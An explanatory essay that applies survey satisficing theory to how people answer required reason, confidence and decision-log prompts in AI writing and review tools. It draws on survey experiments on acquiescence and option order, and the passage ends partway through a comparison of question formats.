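# Survey satisficing as a model of how people answer required reasoning prompts in AI tools

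## Required reasoning prompts and the good-enough answer

A required reasoning prompt is a step in a software tool where the user must give a reason, a confidence level or their own answer before continuing. Suppose an AI writing assistant suggests adding a second dataset to a student's draft proposal for a data project. When the student clicks "accept", a box opens with the question "Why are you accepting this suggestion?", and the tool won't apply the revision until the box contains some text. The student types "seems reasonable", and the tool adds the revision to the draft.

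In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) required students in an American data science course to explain their decisions about AI suggestions. The students' reasons included "worth adding" and "it's reasonable". Survey researchers have seen similar answers for decades from people trying to finish a questionnaire. They explain many of these answers by satisficing, which means settling for a good enough answer instead of working out the best one. If this explanation also applies to AI tools, it predicts how users will respond to required reasoning prompts.

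### What designers hope for

Most AI tools make it very easy to accept their output. According to Tao and colleagues, commercial writing assistants typically return a long list of suggestions, followed by a single question about whether to apply them all. Users can accept everything with one click, but to choose among the suggestions they have to evaluate and act on each one. Designers add a required step, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function, to interrupt quick acceptance and make the user think. The aim is to reduce overreliance, which means accepting AI output that is wrong. A step that merely made people reject more of everything would be no improvement, since they would reject good suggestions along with bad ones.

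The most familiar kind of required reasoning prompt is the justification prompt, which requires users to write why they accept or reject something. The hope is that trying to put a reason into words will make people notice when they don't have one. Tao and colleagues compare it to prompted self-explanation, a teaching technique in which learners find gaps in their knowledge by explaining their reasoning. The written reason is also a record that a teacher or auditor can read later.

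With a confidence prompt, the user rates how sure they are, often on a scale from 1 to 5. Someone who has to choose a 2 might go back and check their decision. The ratings also let a supervisor test calibration, that is, whether people are right more often when they feel sure than when they have doubts.

Other tools hold back the AI's output until the user has committed to an answer. Their designers worry about anchoring, in which people's judgments tend to stay close to a number or draft they have already seen. A person who writes down their own view first can compare the AI's version with it.

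### The decision log, a working example

Mahmoud Elkhodr and Ergun Gide, who teach at CQUniversity in Australia, have combined all of these in one assignment. In *Students are asking for AI guidance, not just policy* (2026), they advise other lecturers to make a "decision log" the main thing they assess. Students record whether they accept, modify or reject each AI output and justify the decision in 50 to 75 words, citing a standard or professional reasoning. The article is a how-to piece by the log's designers, although Tao and colleagues cite it as news coverage of the practice. It is therefore good evidence of what the designers intend and weaker evidence that the log works.

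*Embedding Generative AI into Systems Analysis and Design Curriculum* (Elkhodr and Gide, 2025) describes the log in use. Postgraduate students, mostly in groups of four, planned a self-service supermarket kiosk for elderly and Indigenous customers. Each member first wrote two requirements without AI, so that the lecturers could see what students thought of before AI influenced them. The group then gave ChatGPT a standard prompt asking for a full set of requirements, and merged the two sets into a list of at least 15. For every decision, students gave a confidence rating from 1 to 5, to check their calibration, and wrote a justification of 50 to 75 words, to show their reasoning and knowledge of the subject. The task therefore required at least 750 words of justification. A later task required ten more justifications of the same length.

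*AI leads, humans lead, or collaborate?* (Elkhodr and Gide, 2026), the published version of the study, rates the justifications of 13 Brisbane groups as 31% strong, 54% adequate, and 15% weak or missing. (It also corrects the earlier version's "four Australian universities" to four campuses and delivery modes of one university.) Overall, these justifications are a good deal better than "seems reasonable", though the students had to meet a word minimum and were working for a mark. The 15% is also probably too low. It represents two groups, and the analysis leaves out two more Brisbane groups that did not follow the log's template. If their reasons were weak too, the count would be four groups out of 15.

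The study cannot show whether writing the reasons led students to better decisions, because every group kept the log and there was no comparison group. The decisions were also partly fixed in advance, since students had to reject at least two AI suggestions in the kiosk task and exactly three out of ten in the later one. Elkhodr and Gide defend such a quota as a way to prevent passive acceptance, but a group that would have accepted all ten suggestions must still reject three.

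### Simon's house seller

The word "satisficing" comes from Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics. Economists of his day usually assumed that people choose the best option available. To do that, a person would have to know every option, work out what follows from each, and rank all the results on one scale. Simon saw no evidence that anyone does this when a choice is at all complicated.

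*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) gives the example of a person selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to take or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price and takes the first offer of at least that much. If the offers run $13,000, $14,500, $16,000, the house sells for $16,000, and the seller never finds out whether a higher offer would have followed. A seller determined to get the best price would need to know the odds of every future offer and the cost of waiting for it, while a satisficing seller needs only an acceptable price.

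In the Nobel lecture, Simon calls this number the aspiration level and says that it rises when good options are plentiful and falls in a harsher environment. Simon adds that in the long run, once the effort of searching is counted, someone who keeps adjusting their aspiration level might do as well as someone who calculates the optimum. Satisficing, as Simon meant it, is how people with limited time and information manage to make decisions, and he didn't consider it a fault.

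The idea took on a less flattering sense when it moved into survey research. *Satisficing in Surveys* (Roberts et al., 2019), a review of 141 articles, traces the move to work by Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin in 1987. In a survey, satisficing means making the least effort that will produce a passable answer. The opposite, optimizing, means carrying out every mental step of answering with full care.

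Simon's seller has to live with the price, but a survey respondent who gives a lazy answer usually loses nothing, because the harm falls on the researcher. The student answering the AI tool's prompt is somewhere in between. A lazy reason may have no consequences if nobody reads it, but a bad revision stays in the proposal. The student could therefore hold a low standard for the reason and a higher one for the draft at the same time.

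### Four steps to an answer

To describe what a lazy answer leaves out, we need an account of a careful one. The standard account has four steps: understanding the question, searching memory for relevant information, forming a judgment, and choosing a response. Tourangeau (1984), in *Cognitive Sciences and Survey Methods*, illustrates these steps with a health survey question about whether the respondent has seen a doctor in the past two weeks.

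People can go wrong at every step of answering even this simple question. Some take "the past two weeks" to mean the last fourteen days, and others think of this calendar week and the one before. They may remember two similar visits as one. They may remember a visit clearly but not its date, and then have to judge whether it falls inside the period. They may also leave out a visit because it embarrasses them, or wonder whether a phone call to the doctor counts. Tourangeau does not claim that everyone follows the steps in order. Some respondents choose an answer before the interviewer has finished reading the question.

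The same steps apply to the student's text box. The student has to work out whether the question is about the dataset's existence, its suitability for the project, or just whether they like the idea. They then have to recall what they know about the dataset and their hypothesis, and judge whether the two fit. The last step is harder than in most surveys because, as Tourangeau points out, an open question has no list of answers to choose from, so the person has to formulate one.

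Survey researchers distinguish weak satisficing, which means going through all the steps of answering carelessly, from strong satisficing, which means skipping memory search and judgment and giving an answer that looks reasonable. Someone who reads "seems reasonable" in a log can't tell whether it came from one of these or from a student who thought hard about the dataset but didn't want to type an explanation.

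### Split-ballot experiments

Survey researchers can't observe these steps directly, so they mostly study them with split-ballot experiments, in which they randomly assign respondents to different versions of the same question. Opinion researchers were already testing wordings this way around 1940, and Roberts and colleagues credit them and their successors with showing that small, seemingly harmless changes in a question can shift the answers.

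Suppose 1,000 people answer the question "Which matters more to you in a phone, battery life or the camera?" A random 500 see battery life listed first, and the other 500 see the camera first. In the first group, 62% choose battery life, compared with 50% in the second. Because people were assigned at random, the groups differ only by chance, apart from the order they saw. For groups of this size, the standard error of the gap is about 3 percentage points. The 12-point gap is nearly four times that, far too large to attribute to chance, so the order of the options must have changed some of the answers.

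The split ballot revealed a difference between the groups without the researchers needing to know what anyone really thinks about phones. Without that knowledge, though, they cannot say which of the two figures is closer to the truth, or identify any respondent who took the first option to save effort. Satisficing is one possible explanation for the difference, but there are others.

Researchers can run the same design on an AI tool. They randomly give half the users a version with the reason box and the rest a version without it, then count how many wrong suggestions each half accepts. The decision log lacks this comparison.

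### Two questions that can have different answers

Whether people give perfunctory answers to a required reasoning prompt is a separate question from whether the requirement changes their decisions. A perfunctory answer meets the requirement in form, but with little of the thought it was supposed to produce. A prompt that collects such answers has not necessarily failed, because the requirement may still change the decision.

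Two hypothetical clerks handle refunds with an AI system that recommends paying or refusing in each case. They must type a reason before confirming a decision. The first clerk is about to approve a payment when the box for the reason appears. Looking for something to type, the clerk glances back at the order, sees that it is four months old, refuses the refund, and types "too late". The reason is very thin, but without the box the company would have paid. The second clerk decides at first sight to follow the recommendation, then writes sixty fluent words about customer loyalty and the returns policy. An auditor would admire this entry, but the clerk would have made the same decision without the box.

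An auditor who had only the two entries would misjudge both clerks. Reading the reasons is the right way to find out whether they are perfunctory, although a short text can hide careful thought and a long one can be padding. But the auditor can't learn from the reasons what a clerk would have done without the prompt. That requires comparing clerks who faced the box with clerks who did not. The clerks here are invented, but Tao and colleagues found a similar split between reasons and decisions among students. Those who had to justify their choices accepted fewer flawed suggestions, even though many of their reasons were superficial.

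Whether real reasons or better decisions matter more depends on why the prompt is there. A hospital or bank that wants an audit trail needs real reasons, so answers like "seems reasonable" are useless to it even if staff are making better decisions. A designer who only wants users to accept fewer bad suggestions can tolerate empty reasons.

Survey research is much more directly relevant to the written answer than to the decision about the AI's suggestion. Survey respondents usually have no further choice to make that the effort of answering could improve. We can therefore learn a lot from decades of questionnaire experiments about when people will type a thin answer, but we need evidence from people using AI tools to learn what they then do with the AI's suggestion.

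## The theory of survey satisficing and what it predicts for AI tools

The survey researcher Jon Krosnick set out the full theory of survey satisficing in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). It starts from the fact that surveys require a lot of mental work and give respondents little in return. *Satisficing* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) lists some typical demands: counting visits to the doctor over the past year, giving thoughtful opinions on a series of political controversies, and reducing the ups and downs of one's life to a single point on a satisfaction scale.

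Many people are willing to answer survey questions carefully at first, because they enjoy expressing their views or want to help the government make better decisions. Krosnick and Alwin suspected that many of them tire of the work early in the interview. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, describes the dilemma they face as the questions continue. They no longer want to work hard, but the interviewer evidently still expects careful answers. They can escape the dilemma by giving answers that are just good enough for the interviewer to accept. Other respondents never wanted to do the work, such as students who fill in a questionnaire as a course requirement. People using an AI tool may be like these students, since they opened the tool to finish a draft and the required reason box delays them.

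### From full effort to none

Krosnick describes a continuum from optimizing through weak satisficing to strong satisficing. Suppose an interviewer asks whether the city should spend more on buses. An optimizer thinks about their own journeys, their neighbors' complaints and the city's other expenses, then says yes. A weak satisficer remembers one crowded bus and says yes. A strong satisficer says yes without remembering anything, because it would be an acceptable answer.

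According to Krosnick, strong satisficers look for a cue in the wording of the question that points to an answer they can easily choose and, if necessary, defend. If they find no cue, they pick an answer arbitrarily.

Roberts and colleagues list the behaviors that the 1991 theory assigns to each form. Weak satisficing produces two of them:

- choosing the first acceptable option in a list
- acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement or say yes whatever its content.

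Strong satisficing produces four:

- preferring to keep things as they are when a question offers that option
- straightlining, which means giving every item in a set the same or nearly the same rating
- saying "don't know" instead of forming an opinion
- choosing at random, or "mental coin-flipping".

Both weak forms of satisficing come from a habit of looking for reasons an idea might be right before looking for reasons it might be wrong. Researchers usually list only plausible options, so respondents who start at the top soon find a reason to favor one, and tired respondents stop there. Similarly, when an interviewer reads out a statement and asks respondents whether they agree, they think of reasons to agree first, and some get tired before they reach the reasons to disagree.

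The two lists overlap. Krosnick later wrote that acquiescence can also be strong satisficing, when people agree without considering the statement at all because agreeing seems polite.

### Difficulty, ability and motivation

People are more likely to satisfice when the task is difficult, their ability is low, and they have little motivation to answer well. Krosnick explains what affects each condition. The task is harder if the question's wording is hard to interpret, the answer requires people to recall and combine a lot of information, the interviewer reads quickly, or something distracts them. Ability is higher in people who are good at complex thinking, have practice thinking about the topic, or have already made up their minds about it. Motivation depends on how much people enjoy thinking, how much the topic matters to them, whether they expect the survey to be useful, how the interviewer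 behaves, and how tired they are.

Rounding numbers is one small sign of satisficing. In *Heaping at Round Numbers on Financial Questions*, Gideon, Helppie-McFall and Hsu (2017) found that respondents with low ability or motivation rounded amounts of money more often, and that respondents in general rounded more often when the question was harder. Using financial records made the task easier and reduced rounding.

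Task difficulty, ability and motivation could all be unfavorable in an AI tool. "Why are you accepting this suggestion?" is hard to answer if the suggestion combines three changes and the user likes only one. Ability here is mostly knowledge of the subject. A statistician may see at once why a dataset doesn't suit a hypothesis, while a student who turned to the tool for help with statistics may have no idea. Motivation may be low if users don't know whether anyone will read their reasons. Krosnick notes that acquiescence is more common in telephone interviews than face to face, presumably because people feel more accountable to someone in the room. They may feel even less accountable when typing into a text box, with no interviewer at all.

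Topic importance has not had the effect that the theory predicts. Krosnick and Alwin expected parents to take more care than other people in rating the qualities they value in a child, but found no difference. Krosnick also reports that acquiescence is no more common among people who care less about a topic. It seems people can care about a topic without caring how well they answer a question about it.

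### What the formula means

Roberts and colleagues write the theory as a ratio:

satisficing = (a₁ × difficulty) ÷ (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

The three a's are the weights of the three conditions. In the 1991 paper, Krosnick allowed that the conditions' effects might add up, but thought that "their relations are more likely to be multiplicative".

Some invented numbers show the difference. A lawyer and a trainee are reviewing changes an AI tool has suggested to a contract, and they must give a reason for each decision. The lawyer's ability is 4 and the trainee's is 2. Both have a motivation of 4 in the morning and 2 by late afternoon. A routine clause has a difficulty of 4 and an obscure one has 8. All the weights are 1.

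| Reviewer | Routine clause | Obscure clause |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer, morning | 4 ÷ (4 × 4) = 0.25 | 8 ÷ (4 × 4) = 0.5 |
| Lawyer, afternoon | 4 ÷ (4 × 2) = 0.5 | 8 ÷ (4 × 2) = 1 |
| Trainee, morning | 4 ÷ (2 × 4) = 0.5 | 8 ÷ (2 × 4) = 1 |
| Trainee, afternoon | 4 ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 | 8 ÷ (2 × 2) = 2 |

On the routine clause, tiredness raises the lawyer's score by 0.25 and the trainee's by 0.5, although both lost the same amount of motivation. On the obscure clause, it raises the lawyer's score by 0.5 and the trainee's by 1. The conditions are "multiplicative", meaning that the effect of each depends on the level of the other two. If they were added instead, the same loss of motivation would raise every score by the same amount.

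The ratio also implies that high ability can't keep the score low for someone with almost no motivation, because the score grows without limit as motivation approaches zero. But a very easy question keeps the score low even for a tired trainee, whose afternoon score would be only 0.1 if the difficulty were 0.4. If a question is hard and a designer can't make users more motivated, the designer could get the same result by making the prompt easier, since halving the difficulty changes the score as much as doubling the motivation.

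Roberts and colleagues label the left side of the formula a probability, but a probability can't exceed 1, and the tired trainee scores 2 on the obscure clause. The scores can therefore only rank situations. We can infer from them that the trainee is more likely to satisfice on the obscure clause than the fresh lawyer is on a routine one, but not that the trainee is eight times as likely.

This makes the multiplicative claim hard to test. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a sum (log difficulty minus log ability minus log motivation) without changing how situations rank, so the ranking alone can't show whether the factors multiply or add. Researchers have to measure how often people give lazy answers, and even then the result may depend on how they compare the groups. Suppose tiredness raises the share of lazy answers from 5% to 10% among lawyers and from 20% to 40% among trainees. The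 increase in percentage points is four times as large for trainees, but the share doubles in both groups.

### Other explanations for the same answers

A careless-looking answer doesn't prove that someone was saving effort. Some researchers attribute such answers to response styles, which are lasting habits of agreeing, disagreeing, or choosing the middle or the ends of a scale. Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert (2010), in *The Stability of Individual Response Styles*, gave the same people two online questionnaires a year apart, with no questions in common, and found that all four habits had an important stable component. *The stability of extreme response style and acquiescence* reports that in an eight-year German panel survey, lasting differences between people explained on average 49% to 59% of the variation in choosing the ends of the scale and in agreeing.

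*Who's a yea-sayer?* (Posten and Steinmetz, 2022) points to habitual trust as an explanation for acquiescence, which psychologists usually explain by an agreeable personality. In survey data from 51 countries, people who trusted others more also gave more affirmative answers to 144 questions on other subjects, with a modest correlation of about 0.25. Posten and Steinmetz acknowledge that trusting people might really hold more of the views in those questions, so they ran further studies with more specific measures. In one, trusting people were more likely to stay with a suggested default when making a real choice. An AI user who accepts every suggestion could likewise be doing so out of trust, without being tired.

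Stable habits don't count strongly against satisficing theory, because two of the causes it proposes, ability and enjoyment of thinking, are fairly stable too. To distinguish satisficing from temperament, researchers have to change the situation. Someone who agrees by temperament should agree as readily on the first prompt as on the fiftieth, while a satisficer should agree more by the fiftieth. Krosnick cites evidence of both lasting and passing influences. People's levels of acquiescence correlate at about 0.75 over one month but only 0.35 over four years. Within a single questionnaire, their levels of acquiescence are also more similar on questions that are close together, which suggests something like a passing mood.

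Krosnick reports that sociologists think respondents agree out of courtesy to an interviewer or researcher of higher social status. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a Social Context*, argues more broadly that many apparent errors come from people trying to cooperate. In everyday conversation, people expect each other to be clear, truthful and relevant, and to give as much information as the listener needs but no more. Research participants assume that the researcher follows the same rules. They often can't ask what a question means, so they work hard to infer it from whatever the researcher has told them.

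Schwarz applies this to an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The instructions told participants that psychologists had written personality sketches after interviews and tests, and that a panel of experts had done the same task very accurately. Participants then read a sketch of someone who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles and had no interest in politics. They judged the person to be probably an engineer, whether engineers made up 30% or 70% of the group the sketch came from. Participants could reasonably conclude from the instructions that the experimenter wanted them to rely on the sketch, though psychologists usually describe the result as a failure to use the percentages.

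On this view, "seems reasonable" might be a cooperative reply. The tool already has the draft and the suggestion, so the user sees no point in describing them again. The remedy would be a clearer question, such as "Which of your hypotheses does this dataset test?" Users might also take the request for a reason as a hint that something is wrong, and may then reject the suggestion without having found any fault in it.

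Limited memory can also produce answers that look lazy. When an interviewer reads out a list of options, people remember the last ones best, and *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions* describes how this adds to the tendency to choose them. Even a respondent who is trying hard may forget the earlier options. A menu on a screen stays in view, so poor memory is a much less plausible reason for choosing an option at one end.

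Memory matters more when people give their reasons later. Some survey respondents say they voted when they did not, and misremembering seems to be part of the reason, though researchers long assumed they were lying to look good. Krosnick describes a study in which Belli and colleagues warned respondents that they might be misremembering and encouraged them to think carefully. False claims fell, and the warning helped more when the election was longer ago. Similarly, a nurse who fills in a decision log at the end of a shift might write a stock reason because they have forgotten the real one.

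The last rival explanation concerns whether people choose to take shortcuts. Krosnick describes respondents as compromising their standards, which sounds like a decision. Mayerl (2013), in *Response Latency Measurement in Surveys*, distinguishes an automatic, unconscious way of answering from a deliberate one. People answer automatically by default, and deliberate only when they have both the motivation and the opportunity to think. Agreeing is an easy habit to fall back on, partly because people rarely have to explain why they agree.

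Mayerl places satisficing theory in the same family of ideas, so the disagreement is fairly narrow, but it matters to designers. If users are choosing the shortcut, a reward or a warning might persuade them to stop. If they take it without noticing, an interruption might work better. Mayerl's telephone survey data supported the idea that quick answers are more prone to acquiescence. But speed is an imperfect sign of carelessness, because people with a strong opinion that comes readily to mind can answer quickly and accurately, just as an experienced lawyer may need only two seconds to see what is wrong with a clause.

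### Eight predictions

Applied to required reasoning prompts, satisficing theory predicts the following:

1. Users will write stock reasons. A strong satisficer will look for a phrase that fits almost any suggestion, such as "improves clarity".

2. Users will accept suggestions by default. A suggestion amounts to a claim that the change would improve the work. Users will think first of reasons why the claim might be true, and many will stop there. A prompt that asks why they are accepting could even encourage this, since it sends them looking for reasons in favor.

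3. When the tool offers a menu of reasons, users will choose one near the top or one that is easy to defend. "Consistent with the guidelines" is safer than "I liked it". Designers can check for the effect of position by shuffling the menu.

4. Users will repeat the same reason or confidence rating. Someone who enters 4 out of 5 for the first suggestion will enter 4 for most of the others. If the tool asks for a percentage, the rounding that Gideon and colleagues found suggests that answers will cluster at numbers such as 80 and 90.

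5. Users will escape to "unsure" or the midpoint of the scale if they can. These can also be honest answers. Krosnick notes that people say they have no opinion when they have mixed feelings, don't understand the question, or think that only an expert should answer it.

6. Answers will get worse as the prompts accumulate. Users will tire, so the twentieth reason will be thinner than the second.

7. Users will avoid whichever choice triggers the prompt. If only a rejection requires a reason, they will accept more suggestions. If only an acceptance does, they will reject more, including some good ones. Survey researchers call this motivated misreporting. It isn't among the behaviors that the 1991 theory lists, but it follows from the same wish to save effort.

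8. All of these effects will be worst where difficulty is high and ability and motivation are low. If the conditions multiply, hard tasks and tired novices will be a particularly bad combination.

Stock reasons, menu choices, repeated ratings and escape answers affect what the user records, while default acceptance and avoidance of the prompt affect the decision itself. These last two could therefore do harm even if nobody reads the reasons. They can also have opposite effects. Default acceptance leads users to accept more suggestions, but when the prompt appears only after an acceptance, users who don't want to type have a motive to reject. The tool's designers might then see users accept fewer wrong suggestions and conclude that the prompt had made them think. To check this, they would also need to count the good suggestions that users rejected.

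In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this prediction. They asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged an error. This requirement made them less likely to correct the AI and more likely to accept its wrong figures. They had to supply a correction instead of a written reason, but in both cases disagreeing takes more work than agreeing.

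A trusting personality or ordinary politeness could explain several of the eight predicted behaviors individually. Satisficing theory differs in predicting that all of them increase together when the task is harder or when users are less able or less motivated. If stock reasons were just as common among rested experts on easy tasks, satisficing would explain them poorly.

### How closely an AI tool resembles a survey

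The best argument for the analogy comes from dependent verification, in which a second survey worker checks the category that a first worker chose for a written answer, while looking at that choice. Beck and colleagues took four principles about it from earlier research: people try to save mental effort, rely on rules of thumb, let their trust in a source override their reasoning, and expect a system's output to be logical, not random. Any of these can lead a checker to let an error through. Checking someone else's category is much the same job as reviewing an AI suggestion, and much closer to it than answering an opinion question is.

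One objection to the analogy with surveys is that a tool user, like Simon's house seller, has something at stake. A lawyer who accepts a bad clause, for example, may have to deal with an angry client. Higher stakes should raise users' motivation and so reduce satisficing, though perhaps only when they make the decision and not when they write the reason for it.

The survey evidence is of limited help in judging whether real consequences would make people more careful. The parents who rated children's qualities had a personal interest in the subject and were no more careful than other people, but their ratings had no consequences for their own children. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus for good performance and found that it made no consistent difference, but a bonus for an online task is a much weaker incentive than the risk of losing a client.

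Unlike most opinion questions, many decisions in AI tools also have a right answer, so users can learn, as survey respondents cannot, that more thought would have led them to a better answer. A student can look up whether a suggested dataset exists, and one who catches a mistake this way might check more carefully next time. But the effort of looking things up makes the task harder and the shortcut more tempting.

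Right answers help researchers because they can compare users' decisions with them, but not every suggestion has a right answer. Tao and colleagues restricted their analysis of students' written reasons to flawed suggestions, because whether a sound suggestion is helpful can depend on what the student wants to write. Even with flawed suggestions, the first author had to go back to the student's draft and the AI's text to interpret brief or ambiguous reasons.

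AI tools also differ from surveys by giving users text to copy, which may change what a low-effort answer looks like. A strong satisficer in a survey has little to work with except the wording of the question, but an AI suggestion often comes with an explanation that the user can paste into the box. The pasted reason may be long, specific and correct even if the user has barely read it. The prediction about stock reasons is therefore an unreliable test. A researcher who counts words or looks for vague phrases would rate the pasted reason highly, and would have to compare it with the AI's explanation to notice the copying.

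Copying the AI's explanation doesn't prove that a user was careless, since they may have checked it, agreed with it and seen no need to rephrase it. An experiment could help distinguish careless copying from considered agreement by hiding the explanation from a random half of users. If users who see it write fuller reasons but accept as many wrong suggestions as those who don't, the fuller reasons aren't a sign of better decisions.

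## Wording experiments on default agreement and option order

The predictions that users of AI tools will accept suggestions by default and pick reasons near the top of a menu are two that rest on survey effects with a long experimental record. Researchers test for both effects with split ballots, reversing a statement or the order of a list to see whether the answers change.

### Agreeing with a claim and its opposite

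Researchers can't detect acquiescence from a single answer, because a person who agrees with a statement may believe it. They therefore write a second statement with the opposite meaning. Suppose a town council asks a random half of residents whether they agree that "the library opens early enough", and the other half whether they agree that "the library does not open early enough". In the first group 60% agree, and in the second 55% do.

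Because the council chose the groups at random, about 60% of all residents would have agreed with the first statement and 55% with the second. The two statements can't both be true, but these figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of residents would have agreed with whichever one they were shown.

The real share could be higher. Here are two towns that would both give the council 60% and 55%:

| How residents would answer | Town A | Town B |
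|---|---|---|
| Agree only that the library opens early enough | 45% | 35% |
| Agree only that it does not | 40% | 30% |
| Agree with both statements | 15% | 25% |
| Agree with neither | 0% | 10% |

In Town B, 25% of residents would agree with both statements and 10% would agree with neither. The second group partly offsets the first in the results, because the experiment measures only the difference in size between them, which is 15 points in both towns.

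Krosnick's 1999 review reports that, across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, while only 42% disagreed with its opposite. Across seven other studies, an average of 22% agreed with both a statement and its reverse, and 10% disagreed with both. Krosnick puts the typical effect of default agreement at about 10 percentage points.

A designer could run the same test on an AI tool by asking half the users "Should this suggestion stay in the draft?" and the other half "Should this suggestion be removed from the draft?" If the percentages of "yes" answers in the two groups add up to more than 100%, some users would say "yes" to either question.

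### Rumors that more people seem to believe

Acquiescence can badly distort estimates of rare beliefs. If only a few people believe a rumor, a small number who agree out of habit can make up a large share of those who say they do. Hill and Roberts (2025) corrected an error in their study from two years earlier in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, but stood by its main finding that the bias is substantial.

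For that study, they asked people in the United States and China 53 questions about rumors and political facts. Each respondent saw either the original statement, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", or a version with the opposite meaning. On all but one question, more people appeared to believe the original claim when they could express that belief by agreeing.

Some of the gaps were large. 64% of respondents endorsed the statement that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new Hillary Clinton emails in October 2016, but only 22% rejected the statement that he had not. The director had alerted Congress, so anyone who agreed with the first version out of habit got the answer right. Similarly, an AI user who accepts every suggestion will look well informed as long as the suggestions are good.

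Hill and Roberts propose a simple correction. They assume that acquiescence raises apparent belief under one wording by as much as it lowers it under the other:

original wording = true belief + bias

reversed wording = true belief − bias

The average of the two figures is then the true belief, and half the gap between them is the bias. For the FBI question, this gives a true belief of 43% and a bias of 21 points. On another question, 24% agreed that regular people sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly, but only 12% disagreed with the reversed statement. The corrected figure is 18%, so the original wording overstated support for violence by a third.

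Hill and Roberts acknowledge that the assumption of equal and opposite bias is untested. It could be wrong if some people overlook the word "not", since that mistake affects only one version. They also checked whether the gaps could be explained by versions that were not exact opposites, but the bias was, if anything, slightly larger on the 35 questions with a clear logical reversal than on the rest.

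### Low effort, politeness or culture

Like any split-ballot experiments, these don't show why the answers changed. People might agree to save effort, but they might also agree out of politeness or deference to the researcher, and some cultures may encourage agreement more than others.

Hill and Roberts's respondents answered online, so politeness toward an interviewer can't explain the results. Deference to the researcher is harder to rule out, because people know that somebody wrote the question.

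If low effort explains acquiescence, people with less ability should acquiesce more. Survey researchers often use education as a rough measure of ability, and Hill and Roberts at first reported that less educated people acquiesced more. But their survey vendor had recorded missing education as −3105 on an eight-category scale. Only 14 of the 2,055 respondents had this code, but they were enough to reverse the result. In the corrected data, more educated people acquiesced more.

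*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, a replication from August 2025, explains this surprising result by repeating the experiment with online respondents from Lucid, the platform Hill and Roberts had used, and from Bovitz, a panel with better response quality. The average wording gap had been about 15 percentage points in the original Lucid survey, but was 12 points in the new Lucid survey and only 5 on Bovitz. More educated respondents again acquiesced more on Lucid, but education made no difference on Bovitz.

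The replication also tested whether deference might explain the link with education. Educated people might half remember the events of 2016 and trust the researchers on the details. If so, the link should be much weaker for recent and famous rumors. One new question was whether the city manager of Springfield, Ohio, had confirmed or denied receiving credible reports of people eating pets. Among Lucid respondents who said they had a postgraduate degree, the wording changed the answers by nearly 25 points. Among Bovitz respondents, it made no significant difference at any level of education.

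The most likely explanation is that many Lucid respondents who reported a postgraduate education were inattentive or lying. Attention checks only partly solved the problem, because the link with education was weaker but still present among Lucid respondents who passed every check.

This supports the idea that carelessness causes a good deal of acquiescence, but random clicking can't explain the gap, because someone who clicks at random will choose "true" as often for a statement as for its opposite. The careless respondents must have preferred "true", perhaps because people who answer surveys for money learn that saying yes helps them qualify for more surveys.

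The effort explanation doesn't easily account for another of Hill and Roberts's findings. They offered some respondents money for correct answers to factual questions, and found similar levels of acquiescence with and without the offer. If people agree in order to save effort, a reward should persuade at least some of them to stop. But a reward can only help people who can work out the answer. Someone who has never heard of an event may think hard and still have to guess.

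Lack of knowledge also complicates the comparison between countries. The gaps were generally larger in China than in the United States, and the largest for any rumor, 43 points, was among Chinese respondents judging whether Barack Obama was born abroad. The difference between countries might reflect a cultural habit of agreeing or unfamiliarity with the rumors. Many of the rumors were about American politics, and Hill and Roberts suspect that Chinese respondents were unfamiliar with them. To test the cultural explanation, researchers would need questions equally familiar in both countries.

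Strong conservatives and strong liberals also acquiesced more than other Americans in the study. Satisficing theory would predict the opposite, since people who have already made up their minds about politics should find political questions easier. In an interview for IGCC's *American Endorsement of Conspiracy Theories Is Smaller Than You Think*, Seth Hill said the researchers didn't fully understand this result. The careless respondents on Lucid may have exaggerated their political views as well as their education, but that is a guess.

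On balance, the much smaller gap in the better panel suggests that low effort, rather than politeness or culture, is the main cause of the large gaps online. The remaining 5 points could come from any of these three, or from honest guessing. The difference between guessing and low effort matters for an AI tool because a warning might help a student who could have checked whether a dataset suits the hypothesis, but it won't help one who doesn't know what to check.

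### Asking without "agree" or "disagree"

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by replacing agree/disagree questions with item-specific questions, whose answer options fit the subject. Instead of asking whether people agree that their health is excellent, they can ask "How would you rate your health?" and offer options from "excellent" to "bad". Agree/disagree questions remain popular mainly because one set of options fits any statement, which saves time in a long questionnaire.

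Agree/disagree questions make more work for respondents. To react to "I am generally a happy person", they have to see that the statement is about how often they are happy, decide how often that is, and then translate the result into agreement or disagreement. The translation can go wrong even when they are careful. Someone who is always happy might disagree because "generally" is too weak, and so give the same answer as someone who is miserable.

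In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) tested the two formats in the European Social Survey, which interviews random samples of people across Europe. In one experiment, respondents in 14 countries said how often doctors discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, with options from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". About an hour later, one randomly assigned group said whether they agreed that doctors "usually" do this, and another said whether they agreed that doctors "rarely" do.

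Because each person answered in two formats, Saris and colleagues could estimate how much of the variation in the answers reflected real opinions. They calculated two figures for each question:

- reliability, the share of the variation that is not random error
- validity, the share of the remaining variation that comes from people's opinions and not from their reaction to the format.

Multiplying the two gives the quality of the question. If the reliability is 0.6 and the validity is 0.7, for example, the quality is 0.42, so opinions account for 42% of the variation in the answers. These are the average results for two of the questions about doctors:

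| Format | Doctors treat patients as equals | Doctors discuss treatment first |
|---|---|---|
| Item-specific ("how often") | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Agree/disagree, "usually" | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Agree/disagree, "rarely" | 0.18 | 0.20 |

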